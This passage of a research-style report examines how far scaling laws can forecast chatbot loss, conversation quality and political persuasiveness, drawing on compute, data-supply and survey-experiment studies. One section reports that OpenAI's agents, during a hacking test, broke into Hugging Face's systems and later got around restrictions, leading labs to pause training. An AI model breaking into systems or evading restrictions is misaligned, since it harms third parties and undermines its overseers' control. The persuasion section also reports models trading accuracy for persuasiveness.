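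The formula may also have the wrong form. Hoffmann's formula adds the size term and the data term, so the benefit of a bigger model doesn't depend on how much data it has. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the benefit does depend on the data, and that increasing both together helps more than adding the two terms predicts. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E, and is the same as Hoffmann's when k is 1. On their own largest runs, which used about ten times the compute of any run in the fit, the old formula was off by 5.2% on average and the new one by 0.7%. However, that test had only three runs, and on another group's largest runs the two formulas did almost equally well, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%.

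Errors of a few per cent matter because loss falls slowly. As the next calculation shows, four years of very fast growth in compute would lower the loss in the worked example by only 10%, so an error of 5% would be half of the projected gain.

### Compute, money and electricity

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows 625-fold in four years. A developer who starts from the larger model in the worked example could then train one with 250 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, and the loss would fall from 2.20 to about 1.98. It would fall by 0.08 in the first year, then by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03, closing about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor each year.

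These small numbers may still represent real differences. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) considers an ideal observer who compares two models' predictions on human text and wants to be 95% sure which model is better. The number of tokens the observer needs is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For the last year's gain of 0.03, that is about 76 tokens, or a few sentences. This calculation does not establish whether a person chatting with the two models would notice the difference.

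It is harder to tell whether computing can keep growing fivefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues use the same rate, from a study of the years 2010 to 2022, and divide it into improvements in chips and growth in spending. Chips give about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, so spending must grow about 3.6 times a year. Over four years, better chips provide a factor of only 4, and spending has to rise about 160-fold, for example from $1 billion for a training run today to $160 billion.

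Spending on that scale isn't obviously impossible, but it would be a large share of what even the richest companies invest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% higher than the year before, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, later raised their plans. This money buys equipment for serving customers as well as for training models, so it is only a rough guide to training spending. Still, if training spending also grew by 77% a year and chips improved as before, compute would rise about 38-fold in four years, far short of 625-fold. Companies can exceed that growth for a while by devoting a larger share of their equipment to training, but only until all of it is used for training.

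Electricity poses a similar problem. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). If a training run takes up the whole site and computing per watt improves as fast as computing per dollar, a run with 625 times the compute over the same period would need about 150 gigawatts, roughly the output of 150 large nuclear reactors. Longer runs or faster efficiency gains would reduce this figure, but they would have to reduce it enormously to make such a run practical.

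Better methods can make up for some of the missing compute. Gundlach's team use an estimate that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8 each year. But including these improvements in the calculation makes it an any-method projection.

### The supply of text

A developer who follows Hoffmann's advice and increases compute fivefold each year needs to increase the amount of text about 2.2-fold each year. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how long the supply of public human writing would last, and revised their estimate in 2024.

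One estimate of the text available for training starts with the number of web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, and the average amount of text on a page. Multiplying these gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Keeping only the 10% to 40% of text that is of high enough quality, and allowing for training on the same text several times, leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, so the median forecast for using up the available text is 2028, with a full range of 2026 to 2032.

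Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. The same team had earlier estimated that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, as Muennighoff and colleagues noted in 2023. The revised forecast counts repeated passes over the same text and filtered web pages, which can be as useful for training as carefully chosen sources. Estimates of when data will run out therefore depend heavily on what developers can learn to use.

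Muennighoff's team measured the value of repetition in about 400 training runs. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. After about 16 passes, the value of further repetition fell quickly. Their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

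D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. For 200 billion tokens, it gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| 4 | 0.8 trillion | 0.75 trillion |
| 16 | 3.2 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| 25 | 5 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
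| No limit | No limit | 3.3 trillion |

If the developer in the worked example could never find more than her 200 billion tokens, then after four years she would have to go over them 25 times to train on 5 trillion. The full version of the law, which also reduces the value of a model too large for its data, gives a loss of about 2.02 instead of 1.98, so she would keep about four-fifths of the projected gain. This may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that repetition never does harm, but in some of the runs with 44 passes the loss began to rise midway through training.

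Developers can also train on other material. Muennighoff's team found that adding computer code could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language alone. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is text that a model writes. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably check the quality of such text on open-ended subjects, and that it is less varied than human language. Both objections apply strongly to conversation, because a program cannot check whether a reply is tactful, and a chatbot trained on uniform dialogue may not cope with the ways real people talk.

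*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a law that covers both repeated text and paraphrases. The researchers fitted it to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict results for models 2 to 20 times larger. They conclude that the law carries over well to larger models, but its typical error was about 8%, almost as large as the four-year gain in the worked example. The law may be precise enough for deciding how many paraphrases to use, but not for forecasting the final loss.

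The shortage of training text is already severe in languages other than English. Muennighoff's team mention 100 million tokens as a realistic amount of filtered text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian in one large web collection. A forecast about conversation in English can't be applied directly to these languages, although a model may carry over some of what it learns from English.

### The pauses of 2026

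Training can also slow down because laboratories choose to pause it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

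OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after further incidents in which agents got around restrictions. The pause covered training, testing and use of the company's most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume training only when it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

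The August pauses affected reinforcement learning, which the scaling formula doesn't cover, since N and D describe pre-training. If a pause stopped pre-training for two weeks, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would have about 6% less than planned, which would hardly change the loss. A year's pause would leave it with a fifth of the planned compute. The table compares this with the other ways the inputs might fall short of expectations, or exceed them, over four years. Every case starts from a loss of 2.20.

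| What happens over four years | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth every year | 625 times | 1.98 |
| Fivefold growth, but with a one-year pause | 125 times | 2.01 |
| Fivefold growth, but no new text | 625 times | 2.02 |
| Spending grows 77% a year and chips improve as before | 38 times | 2.04 |
| Compute only doubles each year | 16 times | 2.07 |
| Fivefold growth, plus better methods at the past rate | Equivalent to 38,000 times | 1.92 |

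With 38 times the compute, the developer has only 6% of what she planned, but she still gets about 70% of the expected reduction in loss. Diminishing returns mean that each further reduction takes more compute, but they also make a forecast of loss less sensitive to mistakes about compute. A forecast of skill may still be sensitive to those mistakes, because if some ability appears only when the loss falls below 2.00, a small shortfall could delay it for years.

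### A floor on loss, but not necessarily on skill

All these figures are illustrative, because the constants depend on the collection of text and how it is divided into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the scale constants in their own laws have no fundamental meaning for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues use another published version of the law, L = 1070/C^0.155 + 1.7. With the compute that the developer has after four years, it gives a loss of 1.85, below the earlier formula's floor of 1.87. The two formulas don't contradict each other, since they describe different data, but neither number is a meaningful comparison for a real chatbot's loss.

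E also doesn't limit how well a machine can converse, because much of the remaining loss comes from uncertainty about what a particular writer happened to say. A chatbot can produce a good reply without knowing whether a stranger had lunch with a sister or a lawyer, and there are usually many good replies. Two models with almost the same loss could differ greatly in how well they choose among those replies, particularly after post-training.

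The floor also applies only to predicting a fixed body of text. Gundlach's team argue that models trained to imitate human writing will become more alike as they approach this floor, because only a limited set of abilities helps to predict that writing. But they are unsure whether this holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on data the models generate themselves, because such models can acquire abilities that human text doesn't contain.

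## From better text prediction to better conversation

Scaling laws forecast a language model's loss, so forecasting how well a chatbot will converse also requires knowing how much its conversation improves when its loss falls by a given amount. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) studied this relationship in Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversation. They trained many versions of Meena, found that those with lower perplexity gave better replies, and suggested that lowering perplexity further could let a chatbot score as well as a human.

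### Meena's scores

Crowd workers rated the quality of each reply by judging whether it made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. When someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit many other remarks. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

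Measuring specificity helps identify evasive chatbots. The team built a trivial bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's DialoGPT chatbot. But none of the trivial bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was only 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

Workers held 100 conversations with each version of Meena about anything they liked, each 14 to 28 turns long, and labelled its replies. The SSA scores fell close to a straight line when the team plotted them against perplexity, and that line accounted for 93% of the variation between versions (R² = 0.93). The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%. People chatting with each other scored 86%, the average of 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity.

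Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that a human-level 86% was "potentially within reach" if developers could lower perplexity further. They gave no date and no target perplexity. Their conclusion depends on the line staying straight below a perplexity of 10.2, and they said it was "unclear whether the trend will continue". They also did not estimate whether the line would reach 86% before perplexity reached its floor. More training on the same conversations would probably not have helped much, since the model had already gone through them 164 times, far beyond the point where repetition loses most of its value.

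A chatbot could also reach 86% without talking like a person. People lose most of their points on specificity, because they sometimes have little to say. A chatbot with 90% sensibleness and 82% specificity would match the human average, but one in ten of its replies would be nonsense, about three times the human rate.

The result that fits the projection least well is in the same paper. The team raised Meena's SSA from 72% to 79%, half of the 14-point gap to human level, without changing the trained model or lowering its perplexity. Two points came from improving decoding, the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Each token was now drawn from the 40 most probable ones, with a slightly different setting for randomness. The other five points came mainly from a rule against repetition. In about a third of conversations, Meena had started to repeat itself towards the end,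 in one case saying over and over that it would love to go to Japan. The new rule discarded candidate replies that shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn.

Even the 72% depended partly on decoding. For each turn, the software generated 20 possible replies and sent the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. On a fixed set of test conversations, this scored about 10 points higher than generating and sending a single reply. The same weights could therefore score anywhere from roughly the low sixties to 79%. Lower perplexity may still have been necessary for these gains, because the team argue that this kind of decoding works well only when the model predicts well. But an analyst forecasting SSA would have had to forecast the decoding methods as well as the perplexity.

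### What later chatbots owed to prediction

A good explanation for Meena's tidy line is that every version trained on the same conversations. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, even if they differ in size and design. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 work on small models.

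Later developers changed the training data and added post-training, which isn't meant to improve prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity figures for different chatbots also usually come from different texts, so an analyst can't simply add ChatGPT to Meena's graph and see whether it falls on the line.

At least some later gains had nothing to do with perplexity. The persona prompt that added 37 points to GPT-4.5's Turing-test score changed none of its weights. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from thousands of models with public weights. It compares pre-trained models with the best post-trained models that used similar amounts of pre-training compute. The pre-trained models came close to the best post-trained ones on a test of knowledge, but were far behind on tests of following instructions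 and of difficult mathematics. A chatbot's knowledge therefore seems to come mostly from pre-training, while its ability to do as a user asks depends much more on post-training.

Prediction still matters. Before post-training, models pre-trained with more compute often scored lower than ones with less, but the best score after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Pre-training appears to determine much of what post-training can achieve, even where the pre-trained model's own score gives little sign of it.

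### How often the line holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common straight-line relationships like Meena's are. They used existing models' scores on 46 established tests and checked whether the scores on each test followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as perplexity. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) did.

On some of the other 28 tests, scores rose and then fell, jumped about or showed no trend. On others, they stayed low and then climbed steeply along an S-shaped curve. Some tests showed inverse scaling, in which models did worse as their loss fell. This could also happen in conversation. If a user asks for a well-known proverb with its last word changed, a model that has learned the proverb better will predict the usual ending more strongly, and so may be more likely to get the request wrong.

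The 39% includes only tests where a straight line predicted scores well, so better text prediction could help on other tests too. A test with an S-shaped curve can show enormous improvement and still count among the 28, because a straight line fitted to the early models would miss it. But a forecaster also needs to know when scores will rise, and for most of the tests the straight line would have predicted that poorly.

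Changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which training data make better conversationalists, even when the conversation test stays the same. Lourie and colleagues tested models trained on two collections of web text on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When they measured loss on web text, models trained on one collection reached good scores sooner as loss fell, but models trained on the other collection did so when they measured loss on computer code.

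Small differences in set-up also affect whether a trend appears. On a test of common sense, one team's scores followed a clean line, while another's rose and fell. The teams used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On a reading test, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a set with a wider range of losses did. Meena's line could be part of a curve, since a curve often looks straight over a short stretch.

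The researchers point out that the 39% comes from one collection of models and that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable. For now, they recommend checking each task separately for a predictable trend.

### Emergent abilities

Sudden improvements are the hardest to forecast. Wei and colleagues (2022) drew attention to "emergent abilities", where models below a certain size score no better than chance on a task and larger models do much better. If abilities appear this way, forecasters can't use small models' scores to predict when the next one will arrive. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

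An invented example shows how scoring can create a jump. A test question has a 20-token answer, and a model gets credit only if every token is correct. Each model in a series has half the loss per token of the one before. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and if mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is e^(−20 × loss).

| Model | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Tokens right out of 20 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
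|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 9.0 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 67% | 13.4 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82% | 16.4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 90% | 18.1 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% | 19.0 | 37% |
| 6 | 0.025 | 98% | 19.5 | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, models 1 and 2 would almost certainly score zero, model 3 would get about two answers right, and model 6 would score 61. An analyst who saw only the first three results might think the method was making no progress. Counting correct tokens would show steady progress from the start. A longer test would also help, because model 2 would get about three answers right out of 10,000.

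The same arithmetic produces saturation, in which a score flattens as it nears its maximum. Two more halvings of the loss would raise the score from 61 to 78 and then to 88, so progress would appear to slow even though the loss kept halving. Some dialogue tests are already saturated. The strongest models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, so it can hardly measure further improvement.

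Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Rosie Zhao and others (2025) in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". All-or-nothing scoring may also be the right choice even when it creates the jump. If a user asks a chatbot for a phone number, a reply with one wrong digit is useless, so the user would experience the change from model 3 to model 6 as a real and sudden improvement.

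Schaeffer's argument therefore helps forecasters, up to a point. If a smooth measure lies behind the jump, they can extrapolate that measure and calculate the all-or-nothing score from it. But they need the model's loss on the correct answers, which may behave differently from its loss on general text. They also need to know how mistakes cluster, because one wrong token in a real reply often leads to others, so the simple formula wouldn't hold exactly.

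### A back-test on thousands of models

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problems with using loss by relating skill directly to pre-training compute. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results, mainly from a public leaderboard, and tested over 2,000 more models themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and the six tests cover instruction-following, advanced science questions, knowledge, difficult mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

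The researchers wanted to know what a given amount of compute makes possible. For each amount, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below, rather than the average score, and fitted an S-shaped curve to those estimates. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% for instruction-following and 54% for mathematics. A developer with that budget and a very good post-training recipe could hope for about those scores.

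For the back-test, they divided the leaderboard's models by date into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. If the curve still holds, 98% of the newer models should fall below it, and the coverage error is the difference between the actual share and 98%. The error stayed within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. It was larger on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, instruction-following, where too many newer models scored above the curve.

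This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can expose a curve that is too low but not one that is too high. If the curve were far too high, every new model would fall below it, but the error would still be only two points because the share can't exceed 100%. The researchers used a second measure that penalises both mistakes, and it was also stable on those four tests. By that measure, accounting for compute helped fairly modestly, as the S-shaped curve had about 21% less error on newer models than a flat line that ignored compute.

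The back-test also covered only about three months, and only amounts of compute within the older models' range. It supports the claim that the relation between compute and skill stays the same for a while, but it provides no evidence about what happens when developers use more compute than anyone has before, which is what most people want to forecast.

The researchers extended the check with models they tested themselves, some from as late as March 2026. The leaderboard curves generally stayed above the best of these scores, again with the main exceptions in mathematics. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated score that a good 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the mathematics test rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Leaked test questions could produce such a rise, but the researchers found no clear sign of leakage when they compared 90 models' scores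 on an older and a newer mathematics test. They attribute the rise to better methods.

None of the six tests is a conversation. Instruction-following comes closest, and it is one of the two tests on which the curve moved. Three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in scores across tests, but only one clearly rose with compute. If good conversation depends on the other two, or on something these tests don't measure, more compute may not improve it much.

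### Longer conversations

Meena's raters judged one reply at a time, and Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that the conversations might be too short to test longer-term memory. In real conversations, people leave things out, add them later and change their minds. Several recent studies have tested whether models that answer single questions well also do well in such conversations.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks, such as coding and arithmetic problems, into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user, itself a language model, first asked how long Jay needs and then supplied the facts one message at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole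 task at once. Little of the drop came from information lost in the splitting, since models given all the pieces in a single message did about 95% as well as with the original wording.

The models often answered too early and then relied on their early answers. A model that said "three hours" before it was told about the melting might never get to the correct answer of five. The decline was mostly in reliability. Scores in each model's best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. Stronger models were more reliable when they got the whole task at once, but in the longer conversations all the models were about equally unreliable.

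*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used harder conversations, in which the simulated user also corrected earlier details and switched between related tasks over seven turns. Its results for three successive OpenAI models give a short trend line. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved from a single message, then the percentage solved when the user's requests kept changing.

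| Task | GPT 5.1 | GPT 5.2 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 98 / 82 | 99 / 83 | 99 / 80.5 |
| Database queries | 72 / 66 | 77 / 61 | 80 / 71 |
| Web research | 49 / 34 | 53 / 50 | 65 / 57 |
| Repairing software | 72 / 0 | 80 / 62 | 86 / 80 |

In arithmetic, the single-message score has hit its ceiling, and the conversational scores differ by only a few problems out of 200, too few to count as a change. On the other three tasks, the newest model did best in conversation. GPT 5.1 scored zero on software repair, but that score is misleading because the model kept using up its allowance of actions. The table doesn't support the idea that long conversations are beyond these models, but newer models don't reliably close the gap between single-message and conversational scores. From GPT 5.1 to GPT 5.5, the gap narrowed in web research and software repair but widened by about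 three points in arithmetic and database queries.

Researchers disagree about why the gap exists. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models have the necessary ability but misread what users intend, and they report a method that greatly reduces the drop in performance. Laban's team also reduced the drop by adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received the whole task at once. As with Meena's rule against repetition, the improvement did not require better text prediction, so conversational scores could jump without any change in the trend in prediction loss.

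The gap also appears with questions from real patients, who may not behave like simulated users. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17 points on the patient's first question and by about 9 points two questions later. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in factual question answering, where a highly capable model could lose its whole advantage over several turns, even when it could look things up.

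Other results are more encouraging. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how safely chatbots talk with children. Weaker models got worse as the conversation went on, but several stronger ones stayed almost level. In *PASK* (2026), which used interactions of up to 60 turns, Google's Gemini-3-Flash improved from 85.6 to 89.2 over roughly the first dozen turns but ended about 17% below its initial score. GPT-5-Mini held steady on several measures in the first test but lost 19% in the second, so steadiness in one kind of conversation doesn't guarantee it in another.

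All-or-nothing scoring matters especially in long conversations, because there is more to get wrong. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions having a cat and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A chatbot that suggests lilies fails, because lilies are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations, but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The researchers chose tasks hard enough to show differences between the models, so this figure does not mean that most ordinary long conversations fail.

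GPT-5.5 may still have got most of the details right, since a response counts as correct only if it meets every requirement. The dialogues have an average of about 30 scored requirements each. If every dialogue had exactly 30, and mistakes were independent, a model that met 97% of them would get about 40% of its responses completely right. Halving its mistakes, so that it met 98.5%, would raise that to about 64%. A modest improvement in handling details could therefore look like a large improvement in conversational ability, and a forecaster who had only the all-or-nothing scores would have little warning of it.

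## Persuasion: a projection from model size and its later tests

Researchers can measure persuasion without marking replies right or wrong. They ask people how much they agree with a statement and see how far a message or conversation moves the answer. In 2024, a team fitted a curve relating these measurements to model size and projected that making models bigger would soon stop making them more persuasive. Overlapping teams ran further experiments in 2025 and 2026. Neither repeated the first experiment exactly, but what they changed affected persuasion more than model size did.

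### The 2024 projection

For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write arguments of about 200 words for positions on ten US policy questions, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults rated their agreement with one of the positions from 0 to 100. Most had first read a model's message, a few had read one by a person, and a control group had read nothing. The persuasive effect is the readers' average agreement minus the control group's.

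Twenty-two of the models had public weights and between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The team gave them all the same brief post-training on 10,000 examples of instructions and responses, so that differences between them would come mainly from pre-training. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time. Their sizes were secret, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

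A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Multiplying the parameter count by 2.72, which is one unit on a natural log scale, added 1.26 points. A tenfold increase therefore adds 1.26 × 2.30 = 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.3. Returns diminish, since going from 100 billion parameters to a trillion adds only as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion.

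Taken literally, however, the logarithmic curve has no ceiling, since it adds 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The team's belief in an "imminent ceiling" came from a second analysis, of why larger models did better. They scored each message's coherence, with one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or less were not persuasive, while those close to three were. After the team adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a reliable difference. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't predict persuasiveness either. The two commercial models already scored three, so if larger models were more persuasive because they were more coherent, even larger ones would gain nothing more from coherence.

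The weak point is that the maximum score is three, so a dull argument and a brilliant one can both receive it. Hackenburg's team also warned that they had not assigned size or coherence at random, so some unmeasured trait could explain the pattern. They added that readers couldn't reply to the messages and that nobody had trained the models to persuade. They thought it plausible that larger models had persuasive abilities that a 200-word message couldn't bring out.

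The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), stated the conclusion more cautiously and compared several curves. The best-fitting curve was S-shaped and levelled off, implying that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion 1.25 points more persuasive. A power law implied a gain of perhaps 5 points. Yet when the researchers predicted each model's result from all the others, the average errors were similar, at 1.40 for the S-shaped curve and 1.51 for the power law. The S-shaped curve had a clearer advantage on other statistical criteria, especially if the commercial models were much larger than 300 billion parameters. Still, the choice between a gain of 1 point and a gain of 5, which could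 decide an election, rested on a modest difference in fit.

Hackenburg and colleagues expected their result to hold for single messages from models that had no special training in persuasion and knew nothing about the reader. Their projection is easier to judge than most because it kept to the same method and they stated its limits in advance.

### Live conversation and post-training

The next experiments went beyond those limits. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person rated their agreement with a position before and after a typed conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers counted 76,977 participants, but a summary of the published version gives 42,357, possibly because some people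 took part more than once.

This time the researchers measured scale by training compute. Across all the models, ten times the compute added 1.59 points of persuasion. Among models with public weights, which the researchers had again post-trained uniformly, it added 1.83 points. Among models that their developers had post-trained, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to rule out a benefit from scale, but it shows that scale was a poor guide to which of the leading models would persuade best.

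This is easier to see in the most persuasive models. The table shows each model's predicted gain over the older version of GPT-4o, calculated from the overall slope of 1.59 and outside estimates of compute, since the developers don't publish their own figures.

| Model | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4o | Predicted gain over GPT-4o of August 2024 | Actual gain | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
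| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | – | – | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 0 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 9.1 |

xAI's Grok-3 had the most compute and gained the least. The March version of GPT-4o gained the most, with no estimated increase in compute. The researchers compared the two versions of GPT-4o directly and found a gap of 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain as much from scale. Even if compute grew fivefold a year, that increase would take a little over three years, whereas OpenAI released the two versions less than eight months apart.

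OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make GPT-4o better at changing people's politics, so the researchers also tested deliberate training for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies for each turn, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. Meena also chose among candidate replies, but by their probability. For two of Meta's Llama models, the method added 2.3 points, about as much as 18 times the compute would have added at the slope for uniformly trained models. It raised a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much compute.

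Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no reliable difference to how persuasive they were. The reward model added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that the commercial models gave more consistent replies, which left the reward model less variety to choose from.

The prompt also affected how persuasive models were. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

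### Conversation compared with a single message

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. By the overall slope, a hundredfold increase in compute would add about 3.2 points. Switching from a message to a conversation can therefore increase persuasion as much as several years of scaling.

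Other researchers have found less benefit from conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work up to October 2025, describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the result depends on how researchers design the interaction and what they measure. The larger British experiments are good evidence that conversation can add a lot, but a forecaster shouldn't add 41% to every result for static messages.

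We can also calculate from the percentages that the static messages had effects of about 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had no apparent advantage despite having more than five times the estimated compute. We would expect this from the 2024 projection, but the two figures come from different experiments, and two models are far too few to establish a ceiling.

### More claims, and more false ones

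The amount of information in the model's messages best explains the gains in conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims and found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' post-training. Those models could all write coherently, yet their effects varied widely, so the coherence score from 2024 can't explain the differences between them.

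Accuracy usually fell when better prompts or post-training made a model more persuasive. When told to supply facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion, because telling a large Llama model to invent information produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

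Among models with uniform post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Someone projecting from those models alone would have expected future chatbots to become more accurate as they became more persuasive. However, the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive but less accurate.

### AI against expert humans

In 2024, no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than messages written by people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the persuasiveness of models and people, and found no overall difference. The studies covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and results varied a great deal between studies.

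*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against more capable people. In experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The first three experiments concerned ten UK policies. The AI persuaders included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to supply information. The effects below are in points, relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

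| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

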